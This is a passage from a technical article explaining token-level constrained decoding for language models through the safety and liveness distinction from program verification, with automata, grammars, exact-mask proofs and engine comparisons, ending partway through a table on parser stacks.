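# Safety and Liveness Properties in Token-Level Constrained Decoding

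## Token masks and the two kinds of requirement

Constrained decoding makes a language model's output obey a formal rule, such as the syntax of a programming language. A language model produces text in small units called tokens, and at each step a constrained decoder blocks every token that would break the rule. Developers mostly use it where another program has to read the output, such as database queries, calls to web services, configuration files and records in JSON (a common text format for structured data). *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Bhat, Dandu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that is asked for a JSON record with a city, a number of days and a temperature unit. Its answer contains all three items, but a parser rejects it because the field names lack quotation marks and there is a stray comma before the closing brace. A better prompt makes such errors rarer,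 but only blocking the offending tokens rules them out.

Some requirements resist this treatment. A ban on two commas in a row is easy to enforce, since the decoder only has to block the second comma. A demand that the output mention a price somewhere is harder, because no single token violates it and the decoder never finds anything to block. Computer scientists who prove programs correct have had names for these two sorts of requirement since the 1970s: safety properties and liveness properties. ("Safety" is a technical term here and carries no suggestion of danger or harm. A rule about commas qualifies.)

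### The generation loop and the mask

A language model has a fixed, finite vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a single character or a run of punctuation such as "}]". The model ends its output with a special end token (often written EOS), which stands for no text.

Generation is a loop. The model takes the prefix, meaning the output so far, and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If $\ell(v)$ is the score of token $v$, its probability is

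$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(\ell(v))}{\sum_{w} \exp(\ell(w))},$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A sampler then chooses a token, either by taking the most probable one or by drawing at random according to the probabilities, and appends it to the prefix. The model computes fresh scores for the longer prefix, and so on until the sampler chooses the end token.

The mask enters between the scores and the choice. It is the set $M$ of tokens permitted at the current step. XGrammar's *Constrained Decoding*, a documentation page for an open-source decoding engine, describes the operation: the engine replaces the score of every token outside the mask with minus infinity, and softmax then gives that token probability zero. The permitted tokens share out the whole probability among themselves in their old proportions:

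$$q(v) = \frac{p(v)}{\sum_{w \in M} p(w)} \ \text{ for } v \in M, \qquad q(v) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Suppose the output must be an array of single digits, such as [1,2], and the prefix so far is "[1". The model gives probability 0.5 to another digit (as in 12), 0.3 to a comma, 0.1 to the closing bracket and 0.1 to everything else. The rule allows only the comma and the bracket, so the sampler picks the comma with probability 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and the bracket with probability 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The model is unchanged, and the comma is still three times as likely as the bracket.

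A token mask directly controls which outputs are possible, but it can also make rare outputs common. Sampling with a mask does not, in general, give the same distribution as removing the invalid outputs from the model's own distribution and scaling up the rest. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) proves this with a small example in which the only valid outputs are "a" and "ba". The model begins with "a" 60% of the time and with "b" 40% of the time. After "a" it ends with probability 0.1. After "b" it writes "a" with probability only 0.01, and then always ends. Without a mask, the model produces "a" with probability 0.06 and "ba" with probability 0.004, so "ba" makes up about 6% of its valid outputs. With a mask, "ba" makes up 40% of the outputs. The mask blocks neither first letter, because both can still lead to a valid output, and once the sampler has chosen "b", the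 mask forces the "a" that the model would rarely have written.

### Automata and grammars

The constraint language $L$ is the set of complete outputs that satisfy the requirement. For digit arrays, $L$ contains [], [7], [1,2], [0,0,0] and infinitely many others, so a decoder needs a finite description of it. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) names regular expressions and context-free grammars as the two usual kinds of description. The paper's system translates a web service's published specification into regular expressions. In the paper's tests, masks built from these expressions eliminated illegal addresses, request methods and arguments from the generated code.

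A regular expression is a pattern built from symbols, alternatives and repetition. The pattern for digit arrays is an opening bracket, then either nothing or a digit followed by any number of comma-digit pairs, then a closing bracket. Every regular expression corresponds to a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a string one symbol at a time, moving between states. It accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state.

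For the digit arrays, take a toy vocabulary of "[", the ten digits, ",", "]" and the end token. The automaton has five states:

| State | Next token | Leads to |
|---|---|---|
| start | "[" | after "[" |
| after "[" | a digit | after a digit |
| after "[" | "]" | closed |
| after a digit | "," | after a comma |
| after a digit | "]" | closed |
| after a comma | a digit | after a digit |
| closed | none | (accepting state) |

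A digit can follow either "[" or a comma. The states after them must still be separate because "]" can follow the opening bracket, giving the empty array, but cannot follow a comma. If the table has no row for a token, the automaton fails, and no later token can undo the failure.

Bhat and colleagues distinguish inputs that a machine *allows*, meaning that it has not failed on them so far, from inputs that it *accepts*. The five-state automaton allows "[1" without accepting it, accepts "[1,2]", and does not allow "[,". All five states can reach "closed", so the automaton allows exactly the strings that at least one continuation turns into a member of $L$. These completable prefixes form the set $\mathrm{Pref}(L)$. A mask for digit arrays should keep the output inside $\mathrm{Pref}(L)$ and permit the end token only in the state "closed".

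In a real vocabulary, unlike this one, a single token such as "1," can cover two moves of the automaton, and different token sequences can spell the same text.

Finite automata also cannot track nesting of arbitrary depth. If an array may contain other arrays, as in [1,[2,[3]]], the automaton has to record how many brackets are open, and no fixed number of states is enough for every depth. A context-free grammar describes such languages through rules that refer to one another. Three rules cover nested arrays: an *array* is a pair of brackets with nothing or a *list* between them; a *list* is an *item*, or an *item* followed by a comma and another *list*; an *item* is a digit or an *array*. The corresponding machine is a pushdown automaton, a finite automaton with a stack. It adds a marker to the stack at every opening bracket and removes one at every closing bracket.

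### Lamport's distinction and its formal version

Leslie Lamport introduced safety and liveness into program verification while working on programs in which several processes run at once. The steps of such processes can interleave in too many orders to test. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, recalls starting from a 1967 paper by Robert Floyd on programs with a single process. Floyd proved partial correctness, which means that if the program stops, its result is right, and termination, which means that the program does stop. Few multiprocess programs are supposed to stop, so Lamport needed a more general property to replace each of these.

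Lamport's original paper, *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), defined a safety property as one which states that "something will not happen" and a liveness property as one which states that "something must happen". Termination is a liveness property. Partial correctness is a safety property because it only forbids stopping with a wrong result, so a program that runs forever satisfies it.

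Traffic lights at a junction have requirements of both kinds. "The two crossing roads never have green at the same moment" is a safety property, while "anyone who presses the pedestrian button eventually gets a green light" is a liveness property. Changing "eventually" to "within ninety seconds" turns the second requirement into a safety property, because after ninety-one seconds of red the lights have violated it and no later green can undo that.

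Eight years later Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider made the idea exact. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, model an execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states. (If the program stops, they repeat its final state for ever.) A property $P$ is a set of such sequences, namely the executions that satisfy it. Let $S^*$ be the set of finite sequences of states and $S^\omega$ the set of infinite ones. Then $P$ is a safety property if every violation has a point of no return:

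$$\text{for every } \sigma \notin P \text{ some finite prefix } \alpha \text{ of } \sigma \text{ satisfies } \alpha\beta \notin P \text{ for all } \beta \in S^\omega.$$

Such an $\alpha$ is a bad prefix: whatever follows it, the requirement stays broken. And $P$ is a liveness property if there are no bad prefixes at all:

$$\text{for every } \alpha \in S^* \text{ there is a } \beta \in S^\omega \text{ with } \alpha\beta \in P.$$

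The "bad thing" that a safety property forbids must happen at an identifiable moment, but the "good thing" that a liveness property requires does not have to. It can be an infinite collection of events, as when a process must keep making progress forever.

Alpern and Schneider concede that nobody can prove a definition of "good things" correct, but they argue that no more permissive definition of liveness would work. Suppose a proposed liveness property does not meet their definition. Then some finite beginning $\alpha$ has no continuation that satisfies the property. This makes $\alpha$ a bad thing that the property forbids, so the property is at least partly a safety property. By the same reasoning, the only property in both classes is the trivial one that every execution satisfies. Many properties belong to neither class. Total correctness, for example, requires both a correct result and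 termination, and Alpern and Schneider show that every property splits in this way into a safety part and a liveness part.

### What a finite observation can settle

The distinction has practical consequences for runtime verification, which checks systems while they run. Its basic tool is the monitor, a program that follows an execution step by step. The execution may go on forever, but at any point the monitor has observed only a finite prefix of it. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) gives a monitor three possible verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. The monitor may report "true" or "false" only if that verdict holds for every possible continuation of what it has observed, so it never withdraws a definite verdict.

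Checking for bad prefixes is enough to catch every violation of a safety property, because every violation contains one. The monitor at the junction can report "false" as soon as both roads show green. The monitor can never report "false" for a pure liveness property, because such a property has no bad prefixes. For example, even after a pedestrian has waited an hour at a red light, the light could still change.

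A monitor can confirm "the pedestrian light turns green at least once" the first time the light turns green, but it can never confirm the rule about the button. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, discuss the general form of that rule, "every request eventually receives an acknowledgement", and show that no finite prefix can confirm or refute it. A pending request may still be acknowledged, and however many requests the system has acknowledged, the next one may never be. A monitor for this property would therefore always report "inconclusive".

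Like a monitor, a constrained decoder has only a finite prefix to work from at each step, but it can act before the next token appears, whereas a monitor only reports. Its output is also supposed to end, unlike the operation of a traffic light, so the definitions of safety and liveness need to be restated for finite strings. *Safety and Liveness on Finite Words* (Geatti, Pessotto and Tonetta, 2025) does this.

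In the digit-array example, a mask can rule out a comma directly after another comma, however probable the model makes it. The array should also close eventually, but this mask can't guarantee that, because it permits both "]" and "," after every digit. If the sampler picks the comma each time, the output continues as [1,1,1,1 without end, and no step contains an error that a mask could have blocked. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *Decode-Time Grammars* that their guarantees concern "what the decoder can emit, not what the model prefers", and that a grammar mask does not guarantee that the output will end or that it will mean the right thing.

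## Safety and liveness for outputs of finite length

Geatti and colleagues adapt the definitions of Alpern and Schneider by considering only finite strings and finite continuations. Let $\Sigma$ be the vocabulary without the end token, and let $\Sigma^*$ be the set of all finite strings of tokens, including the empty string. A constraint language $L$ is a safety language if

$$\text{for every } \sigma \in \Sigma^* \text{ outside } L, \text{ some prefix } \alpha \text{ of } \sigma \text{ satisfies } \alpha\beta \notin L \text{ for all } \beta \in \Sigma^*.$$

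It is a liveness language if

$$\text{for every } \alpha \in \Sigma^* \text{ there is a } \beta \in \Sigma^* \text{ with } \alpha\beta \in L.$$

The wording is almost the same as before, but a finite string is a prefix of itself, so a string that violates the property can now be its own bad prefix. Small changes to a requirement can move it out of the safety class. "The output consists only of digits" defines a safety language because no continuation can remove a letter that has already been written. "The output consists only of digits and has at least one" does not define a safety language, because the empty string violates it but can be extended with a digit to satisfy it.

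### Safety languages are the prefix-closed ones

A set of strings is prefix-closed if it contains every prefix of each of its members. Geatti and colleagues prove that the safety languages over finite strings are exactly the prefix-closed ones.

Suppose that $L$ is a safety language but is not prefix-closed. Then $L$ contains some string $\sigma$ with a prefix $\tau$ outside $L$. Because $L$ is a safety language, $\tau$ has a bad prefix $\alpha$, and no string that begins with $\alpha$ belongs to $L$. But $\sigma$ begins with $\tau$, and therefore with $\alpha$, which contradicts $\sigma \in L$.

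For the converse, suppose $L$ is prefix-closed and let $\sigma$ be any string not in $L$. If some continuation $\sigma\beta$ belonged to $L$, its prefix $\sigma$ would belong to $L$ too. So no continuation of $\sigma$ belongs to $L$, and $\sigma$ is its own bad prefix.

Roşu (2012), in *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring*, defines safety for finite sequences as prefix-closure, because nothing can recover from a bad event. Fusco and Aldini (2025), in *A Cut-Free Sequent Calculus for the Analysis of Finite-Trace Properties*, describe both safety and liveness using $\mathrm{Pref}(L)$, the set of prefixes that can be completed to a string in $L$. $L$ is a safety language when $\mathrm{Pref}(L) = L$, and a liveness language when $\mathrm{Pref}(L) = \Sigma^*$. For most practical requirements, $\mathrm{Pref}(L)$ lies strictly between $L$ and $\Sigma^*$.

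A corollary of the theorem gives a quick test for safety. The empty string is a prefix of every string, so every nonempty safety language contains it. If some output satisfies a requirement but the empty output violates it, the requirement is not a safety property.

"The output is valid JSON" is not a safety property, although it is the standard example of what constrained decoding can deliver. An empty text is not valid JSON, and neither is "{", but both can be continued into valid JSON. Valid JSON is not a liveness property either, because no continuation can repair a text that begins with "}". A text becomes irreparable only when it has no valid continuation, and it can be invalid for hundreds of tokens before it closes without reaching that point. A constrained decoder therefore has to test whether the text so far can be completed into a valid output. *ChopChop* (2025), which presents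 a framework for constraints on meaning as well as syntax, bases its general definition of constrained decoding on this test.

Prefix-closure also limits what a system can guarantee when its user can interrupt it. If the user can stop the text at any token and keep what is there, every prefix of a possible output is also a possible output. Geatti and colleagues show that such a system satisfies a requirement only if every prefix of every output satisfies it. The system cannot guarantee that its output contains a citation, because the user may stop it before the first token. If the requirement is that any nonempty output must end with a full stop, the system can comply only by writing nothing but full stops.

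### Reading the class off an automaton

Geatti and colleagues give a mechanical test for each class when a finite automaton describes the requirement. They adapt constructions for infinite sequences from Alpern and Schneider's *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (1986). They first reduce the automaton by deleting every state from which it cannot reach an accepting state, then make all the remaining states accepting. The result, called the closure, rejects a string only if it has no move for some token, so it accepts exactly the strings in $\mathrm{Pref}(L)$. The requirement is a safety property if the closure accepts the same strings as the original automaton. It is a liveness property if the closure accepts every string.

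In the automaton for digit arrays, every state can reach "closed", so no states need to be deleted. The closure accepts "[1", which the original automaton rejects, so the requirement is not a safety property. It is not a liveness property either, because the closure still rejects "[,".

By contrast, the rule that every "Question:" in a text must have an "Answer:" somewhere after it is a liveness property, because the closure of its automaton accepts all strings. The automaton needs only two states, "nothing pending" (accepting) and "answer pending" (not accepting), and each has a move for every token.

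Both properties are easy to check on a deterministic automaton, which has at most one move per state and token. Once the automaton is reduced and contains only states that some string can reach, it describes a safety property if every state is accepting, and a liveness property if every state has a move for every token. Nondeterministic automata, which may have several moves for the same token, are harder to check. Geatti and colleagues prove that both tests are then PSPACE-complete, which puts them among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory. For a requirement written in temporal logic, their liveness test needs exponential memory, and they leave open whether a better one exists.

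A safety property can also be too complex for any finite automaton to check. Geatti and colleagues give as an example the language of strings over $a$ and $b$ that have no prefix made of one or more $a$'s followed by equally many $b$'s. This language is prefix-closed, but checking it takes a counter with no upper limit. The same is true of the rule that no bracket may close unless an earlier one is still open.

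### Splitting a requirement into two parts

Digit arrays and valid JSON belong to neither class, but each is a combination of the two. Geatti and colleagues prove that every regular language, meaning every language that a finite automaton can describe, is the intersection of a safety language and a liveness language. This carries Alpern and Schneider's decomposition over to finite strings. The two parts are

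$$L_{\text{safe}} = \mathrm{Pref}(L), \qquad L_{\text{live}} = L \cup (\Sigma^* \setminus \mathrm{Pref}(L)).$$

The safety part contains the completable prefixes, and any prefix of a completable prefix is itself completable. The liveness part contains the members of $L$ together with every string that is not completable. It is a liveness language because every completable string has a continuation in $L$, and every other string already belongs to $L_{\text{live}}$. A string in both parts lies in $\mathrm{Pref}(L)$, so it can only be in $L_{\text{live}}$ as a member of $L$, and the intersection is exactly $L$. This argument does not depend on automata, so it also covers JSON. Geatti and colleagues build an automaton for each part, which also shows that both parts of a regular language are regular.

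For digit arrays, the safety automaton is the five-state machine with every state accepting. The liveness automaton adds a sixth state, "broken", and accepts only in "closed" and "broken". Every move missing from the five-state machine leads to "broken", and the automaton never leaves it. Both automata accept "[1,2]". The safety automaton accepts "[1", but the liveness automaton rejects it because it stops in the state "after a digit". The safety automaton rejects "[,", while the liveness automaton accepts it because it ends in "broken".

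The liveness part includes strings that cannot be extended to a valid output. If it excluded "[," and everything that begins with it, "[," would be a bad prefix and the part would no longer be a liveness language. With this division, every invalid output fails exactly one of the two parts. An unfinished output fails the liveness part, and a broken one fails the safety part.

Other splits are possible, and balanced brackets are often easier to describe as "every closing bracket has a matching opening bracket before it" and "every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket after it". The first condition defines $\mathrm{Pref}(L)$. The second is stricter than the liveness part in the formula because it does not automatically admit strings with a stray closing bracket.

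Alpern and Schneider also prove that any property is the intersection of two liveness properties, and their argument works for finite strings. For example, "is a digit array" is the intersection of "is a digit array or ends in a comma" and "is a digit array or ends in an opening bracket". Any string can be made to satisfy either of these by adding one token, but only digit arrays satisfy both. Two requirements that a text can always still meet separately may even be impossible to meet together, as with "ends with a full stop" and "ends with a question mark". The intersection of two safety properties, by contrast, is always a safety property, because the intersection of two prefix-closed sets is prefix-closed.

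### Finite strings and padded sequences

The theory so far does not cover the failure in which an output never ends. An endless output such as [1,1,1,… is not a finite string, so a language of finite strings neither contains nor excludes it. Describing this failure requires a setting that includes both endless and finished outputs.

Alpern and Schneider represent a program that stops by repeating its last state forever. If we repeated the last token of a finished text in the same way, an output that ends after "1" would be indistinguishable from one that writes "1" forever. In *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali (2014) instead repeat a separate "end" event, which they consider more natural when a sequence records actions. Tokens resemble actions in this respect, and a language model's existing end token can serve as padding.

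Write $e$ for the end token. An output $w$ that ends becomes $w e^\omega$, the text followed by end tokens forever. An output that never ends is an infinite sequence of ordinary tokens, a member of $\Sigma^\omega$. No other sequences count, since no text follows an end token. Two properties now come apart:

$$\text{ends only when in } L: \ \{w e^\omega : w \in L\} \cup \Sigma^\omega, \qquad \text{ends}: \ \{w e^\omega : w \in \Sigma^*\}.$$

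"Ends only when in $L$" is a safety property, because an output that violates it must end after some text $w$ outside $L$, and $w$ followed by one end token is a bad prefix. "Ends" is a liveness property, because any unfinished output can still end. An output with both properties ends after a text in $L$, which corresponds to total correctness.

The safety property alone is partial correctness, which a correct mask provides. Alpay and Senturk prove this from two facts about the mask. Every permitted token keeps the text in $\mathrm{Pref}(L)$, and the mask permits the end token only when the text is in $L$. Any output that ends is therefore in $L$.

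A mask that keeps the text completable guarantees more than partial correctness does. The table compares four outputs of the digit-array decoder, with and without a working mask.

| Output | Ends only when in $L$ | Text stays in $\mathrm{Pref}(L)$ | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1,2] and then the end token | yes | yes | yes |
| [1 and then the end token | no | yes | yes |
| [1,1,1,… without end | yes | yes | no |
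| [,1,1,1,… without end | yes | no | no |

The last row shows a loophole in partial correctness. A decoder that let the model write anything and only withheld the end token until the text was valid would be partially correct, but after "[," it would have to withhold the end token forever. A mask that keeps the text in $\mathrm{Pref}(L)$ prevents this. The third row, [1,1,1,…, still satisfies both safety properties, and no stricter safety property can exclude it without also excluding some valid array, because each of its prefixes is also a prefix of an array that closes.

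The two halves of total correctness call for different kinds of proof, as Alpern and Schneider point out. A safety proof needs an invariant, something that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Alpay and Senturk's invariant is that the text is completable. A proof of termination needs a quantity that shrinks at every step and cannot shrink forever, and an ordinary grammar mask supplies no such quantity. (A token limit does, in the same way that a deadline turned the pedestrian light into a matter of safety.)

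The same gap appears in software for business processes. De Giacomo and colleagues describe DECLARE, a framework that offers a worker only those tasks after which the process can still finish correctly, and lets the process end only when all its rules hold. A token mask imposes the same two conditions. De Giacomo and colleagues can conclude that the process reaches a final state only by assuming that nobody stays in a loop forever.

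### Requirements that change class

The choice of encoding can change whether an error counts as a safety or a liveness violation. Suppose a model writes "[1" and stops. Over finite strings, this output fails the liveness part, because more tokens could have completed the array. In the padded encoding, it violates a safety property at the end token, because nothing can follow that token. Similarly, "contains a citation" is a pure liveness property over finite strings. With padding, a text that ends without a citation can no longer be fixed, so the requirement has a safety part, "does not end before a citation has appeared", which a mask can enforce.

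Geatti and colleagues demonstrate a change of class with the formula

$$G(p \rightarrow X q).$$

The formula $G(p \to X q)$ is written in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences. $G$ means "at every position" and $X$ means "at the next position", so the formula requires that every position where $p$ holds has a next position where $q$ holds. If $p$ stands for "this token is a euro sign" and $q$ for "this token is a digit", then a digit must immediately follow every euro sign.

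Over finite strings, this is neither a safety property nor a liveness property. It is not a safety property because a text that ends in "€" violates it, having no next position, but adding "5" repairs the violation. It is not a liveness property because nothing can repair "€x". Over infinite sequences, there is always a next position, so the formula is violated only when something other than a digit follows a euro sign. No continuation can repair that, so the formula expresses a safety property. With padding, the non-digit may be the end token.

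The formula still admits the same finished outputs in both settings. De Giacomo and colleagues checked this pattern, which they call chain response, along with the other standard DECLARE patterns, and found that all but one keep their meaning under padding. Padding can change the meaning of other formulas. For example, "every token is a digit" holds for the finite string "123" but fails once end tokens follow it. Rewriting the formula as "every token before the end is a digit" fixes this.

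The trouble in the euro example comes from the strong "next", which requires a next position to exist. A weak "next" applies only if there is a next position, so the rule becomes that anything directly after a euro sign must be a digit. This version is a safety property over finite strings too. *A first-order logic characterization of safety and co-safety languages* (2022) generalizes this by proving that a fragment of temporal logic without the strong "next" captures exactly the safety languages of finite strings that the full logic can express.

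A length limit such as "at most 100 tokens" is a safety property over finite strings, even though a text of exactly 100 tokens has no permitted continuation. Roşu calls a safety property *persistent* if every sequence in it can continue without violating it, and shows that only persistent safety properties match the safety properties of infinite sequences. A length limit is not persistent, and without padding, every infinite sequence violates it.

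### Common requirements and their classes

The classes below are defined over finite strings. "Neither" means that only some violations are repairable, so the requirement has nontrivial safety and liveness parts.

| Requirement | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The letters "hell" never appear in a row | safety | Later text cannot remove them |
| "Hell" never appears as a whole word | neither | "hell" can still become "hello", but "hell" followed by a space is final |
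| At most $N$ tokens | safety | Every prefix of a short text is at least as short |
| At least $N$ tokens | liveness | Any text can grow |
| Exactly $N$ tokens | neither | A short text can grow, but a long one cannot shrink |
| "Answer:" appears only after "Reasoning:" | safety | An answer that comes too early stays too early |
| Contains a citation | liveness | A citation can follow any text |
| Last token is a full stop | liveness | A full stop can follow any text |
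| Every opened bracket closes later | liveness | The missing brackets can follow at the end |
| Brackets balance | neither | A missing closing bracket is repairable, a stray one is not |
| Valid JSON | neither | "{" is repairable, "}" is not |
| Ends | both (trivial) | Every finite string ends; with padding, this is a liveness property |

Several of these cases depend on small differences in wording. A ban on the letter sequence "hell" is a safety property, and a developer will probably think of a ban on the word the same way. But if the ban applies only to the whole word, a filter that treats every violation as final will also block "hello".

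Requirements on meaning are harder to classify because their class depends on how unfinished text is judged. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) defines harm so that a harmful response stays harmful whatever tokens follow. This makes "contains nothing harmful" a safety property by definition. The definition is plausible for some content, such as working instructions for a weapon, which a later warning does not make harmless. It fits less well when a response states a dangerous medical claim in order to refute it, because a judge may find the first half harmful but not the whole. If harm is judged on the whole text, the set of harmless outputs is not prefix-closed, so the requirement is not a safety property.

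## How a mask keeps an output completable

A constrained decoder has to test whether a text can still become valid, since a test of whether it is valid already would block even the opening bracket of an array. For a prefix $u$, the exact mask contains

$$\text{a token } t \text{ if and only if } utw \in L \text{ for some } w \in \Sigma^*, \qquad \text{the end token if and only if } u \in L.$$

The condition on $t$ means that $ut$ lies in $\mathrm{Pref}(L)$. After "[1", the exact mask for digit arrays contains the comma, because $w$ can be "2]", and the closing bracket, because $w$ can be empty. After "[1,2]" it contains only the end token.

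### Why the exact mask works

Suppose $L$ is nonempty. Then the empty string is a completable prefix, because every member of $L$ continues it. Now suppose the text so far, $u$, is completable and the sampler chooses a token $t$ from the mask. By the definition of the mask, $utw$ is in $L$ for some string $w$, so $ut$ is completable too. By induction, every prefix the decoder produces lies in $\mathrm{Pref}(L)$.

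The decoder also never gets stuck. Since $u$ is completable, $uv$ is in $L$ for some $v$. If $v$ is empty, then $u$ is in $L$ and the mask contains the end token. Otherwise $v$ begins with some token $t$, the rest of $v$ serves as $w$, and the mask contains $t$. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so the sampler can always choose a permitted token unless a separate sampling filter has discarded them all.

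Together with the rule for the end token, this gives partial correctness. Some valid completion always exists, but nothing guarantees that the sampler will produce one.

The exact mask also removes no valid output, because every prefix of a member of $L$ is completable. It is the only mask that does this while keeping every prefix completable, since blocking another token would remove every valid output that continues with it, and permitting another would allow a prefix with no completion. Alpay and Senturk prove that the mask depends only on the language, so two grammars for the same language give the same mask, although one grammar may take longer to process.

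For a valid output, masking can only raise the probability. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding: Harmful or Beneficial?*, write $Z_i$ for the total probability that the model gives to the permitted tokens at step $i$. The masked decoder divides the chosen token's probability by $Z_i$ at each step, so a valid output $y$ with $n$ steps has probability

$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n} \geq p(y).$$

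This formula accounts for the distortion in Alpay and Senturk's example. Masking divides the probability of "a" by 0.1 and that of "ba" by 0.01, so it scales up "ba" ten times as much as "a". Nguyen and colleagues found on eleven open models that constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding in answer quality when both used the same prompt and output format.

The model has far more choice at some steps than at others. Zhang and colleagues measure this choice in "free bits", the sum over all steps of $\log_2$ of the number of permitted tokens. When the toy decoder for digit arrays writes [1,2] and ends, its masks permit 1, 11, 2, 10, 2 and 1 tokens, for a total of about 8.8 free bits. Without masks, all 14 tokens in the toy vocabulary would be permitted at each of the six steps, for a total of 22.8.

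### Soundness and completeness

Real masks are not always exact, and *ChopChop* defines terms for the two ways they can fail. Its decoder relies on a checker, a function that takes a prefix and returns yes or no. The checker is *sound* if every prefix it accepts is completable, and *complete* if it accepts every completable prefix. Likewise, a constrained decoder is sound if every string it returns satisfies the constraint, and complete if it has a nonzero probability of returning each valid string.

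An exact mask amounts to a checker that is both sound and complete. Such checkers exist for context-free grammars, but not for every property of programs. For type safety in TypeScript, *ChopChop* guarantees only completeness.

A decoder can be sound even when its checker is not. *ChopChop*'s general algorithm keeps a list of candidate prefixes. It takes one from the list and, if the checker accepts it, adds all its one-token extensions to the list. When a candidate ends with the end token, the algorithm tests the finished string directly and returns it only if it is valid. An unsound checker therefore makes the algorithm waste time on prefixes that can't be completed into a valid string, but the algorithm never returns an invalid one.

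Completeness also depends on the sampler. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, can return only one string, whatever the checker does. *ChopChop* therefore requires only that constrained decoding can return every valid string that the same sampler could produce without the constraint, with at least the same probability. A complete checker achieves this for top-$k$ sampling, which draws from the $k$ most probable tokens, and for top-$p$ sampling, which draws from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability exceeds $p$. This includes greedy decoding, which is top-$k$ sampling with $k = 1$. The result does not extend to deterministic beam search, which follows several of the most probable prefixes at once. Discarding a prefix that cannot lead to a valid string can make the search keep another prefix that it would otherwise have ignored, and it may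 then end with a different valid answer.

These terms are not standard. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) reports "soundness bugs" in existing engines, such as masking tokens that should stay available. In the terminology of *ChopChop*, which shares two authors with that paper, this would be incompleteness.

### What an inexact mask costs

If a mask lets the model write "[,", the decoder can never allow the end token after that. Generation then either runs out of allowed tokens or continues until the serving system stops it. A decoder that only masks never removes a token it has written, but *ChopChop*'s algorithm could return to "[" and try another token.

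A mask that is too strict never allows an invalid output, but it also blocks some valid ones. If it blocks "]" directly after "[", the model cannot write the empty array and has to invent a digit when a query has no results. If it also blocks digits there, the decoder gets stuck even though the prefix can be completed. The proof that an exact mask never gets stuck relies on the mask containing the first token of some valid continuation, and a mask that is too strict may not contain one.

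Both faults occur in practice. In *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) replayed 1,000 real programs each in Java, Go and SQL through several engines and checked whether each engine permitted the actual next token. Most engines handled more than 99% of the programs. One engine, Formatron, handled only 67% of the SQL queries because it rejected column aliases (new names that a query gives to columns). All the programs in this test were valid, so it can reveal masks that are too strict but not masks that are too loose. Only the JSON part of the study included documents that an engine should reject, with 2,072 invalid ones.

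SynCode, another engine, has had both problems. According to Li and colleagues, it checks only the first two grammar symbols in each token, which lets some invalid tokens through. With nested arrays, a check of this kind would accept the token "]]]" after "[[1" because only the third bracket is unmatched. Park and colleagues found that SynCode also blocked valid tokens in Go programs with all three vocabularies they tried, and Li and colleagues excluded it from their comparison because it rejected the correct next token too often.

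### From conditions to a table of tokens

The exact mask is defined over infinitely many possible continuations $w$, so an engine needs a finite way to decide whether a valid one exists. *Prompting Is Programming* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, 2022) presented an early attempt in LMQL, a query language for language models. Users write conditions next to the prompt, such as "the joke has fewer than 20 words" or "the punchline has more than 10 characters". LMQL evaluates each condition on the unfinished text, works out whether the result can still change, and derives a mask from this partial evaluation. A twentieth word would permanently violate the word limit, so the mask blocks it. A five-character punchline also fails its condition, but adding more characters can still satisfy it.

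Checking each condition separately can produce a mask that allows too many tokens, because two conditions may each be satisfiable but not together. Using a single automaton for the whole requirement avoids this problem.

For a regular language, an engine can do nearly all the work before generation starts. It builds the automaton for the pattern and deletes every state that cannot reach an accepting state. From each remaining state, it then runs every token of the vocabulary through the automaton, character by character. If the automaton gets to the end of the token without failing, the engine records the token and the state it leads to. For digit arrays and a vocabulary with a few longer tokens, the result looks like this:

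| State | Permitted tokens and the states they lead to |
|---|---|
| start | "[" → after "["; "[]" → closed |
| after "[" | "1" → after a digit; "1," → after a comma; "2]" → closed; "]" → closed |
| after a digit | "," → after a comma; ",2" → after a digit; "]" → closed |
| after a comma | "1" → after a digit; "1," → after a comma; "2]" → closed |
| closed | the end token only |

During generation, the row for the current state is the mask. After the sampler chooses a token, the decoder moves to the state recorded for that token and reads that state's row, without rescanning the text.

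Koo, Liu and He (2024), in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, obtain such tables with a standard operation on automata. They describe the vocabulary as a transducer (an automaton that also writes output) that reads tokens and writes their characters. Feeding these characters into the automaton for the pattern gives a single automaton that reads tokens directly. They prove that this automaton accepts a token sequence exactly when its text matches the pattern.

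A vocabulary may lack the tokens to spell every string that matches the pattern. Koo and colleagues mention a pattern for hexadecimal numbers with a vocabulary that contains only the digits 0 to 9, so the decoder can produce only the numbers without letters. If a pattern *requires* a missing character, some states can reach acceptance through characters but not through tokens. The engine must delete these states after combining the two machines, or the decoder can get stuck.

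Koo and colleagues point out that JSON records with a fixed schema (a list of fields and their types) form a regular language, because the schema limits the nesting. They asked two Gemma models to answer exam questions in such a format. With a mask, all of the answers followed the schema, compared with 9% of the smaller model's answers and 65% of the larger model's without one.

Some rows of the table are very long, such as those for states inside a quoted string, where nearly every token is permitted. Koo and colleagues use ready-made masks for such states. XGrammar's documentation describes a compact format with one bit per token, or about 16 kilobytes per mask for the 128,256 tokens of the Llama 3 models.

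### Grammars and the parser stack

With a context-free grammar, a table of states is not enough, because the mask also depends on the stack. Take nested arrays with single digits, at a point directly after an item, and let the stack hold one marker for each open bracket:

| Token | Permitted? |
|---|---|
| "," | always |
| "]" | always |
| "1" | never |
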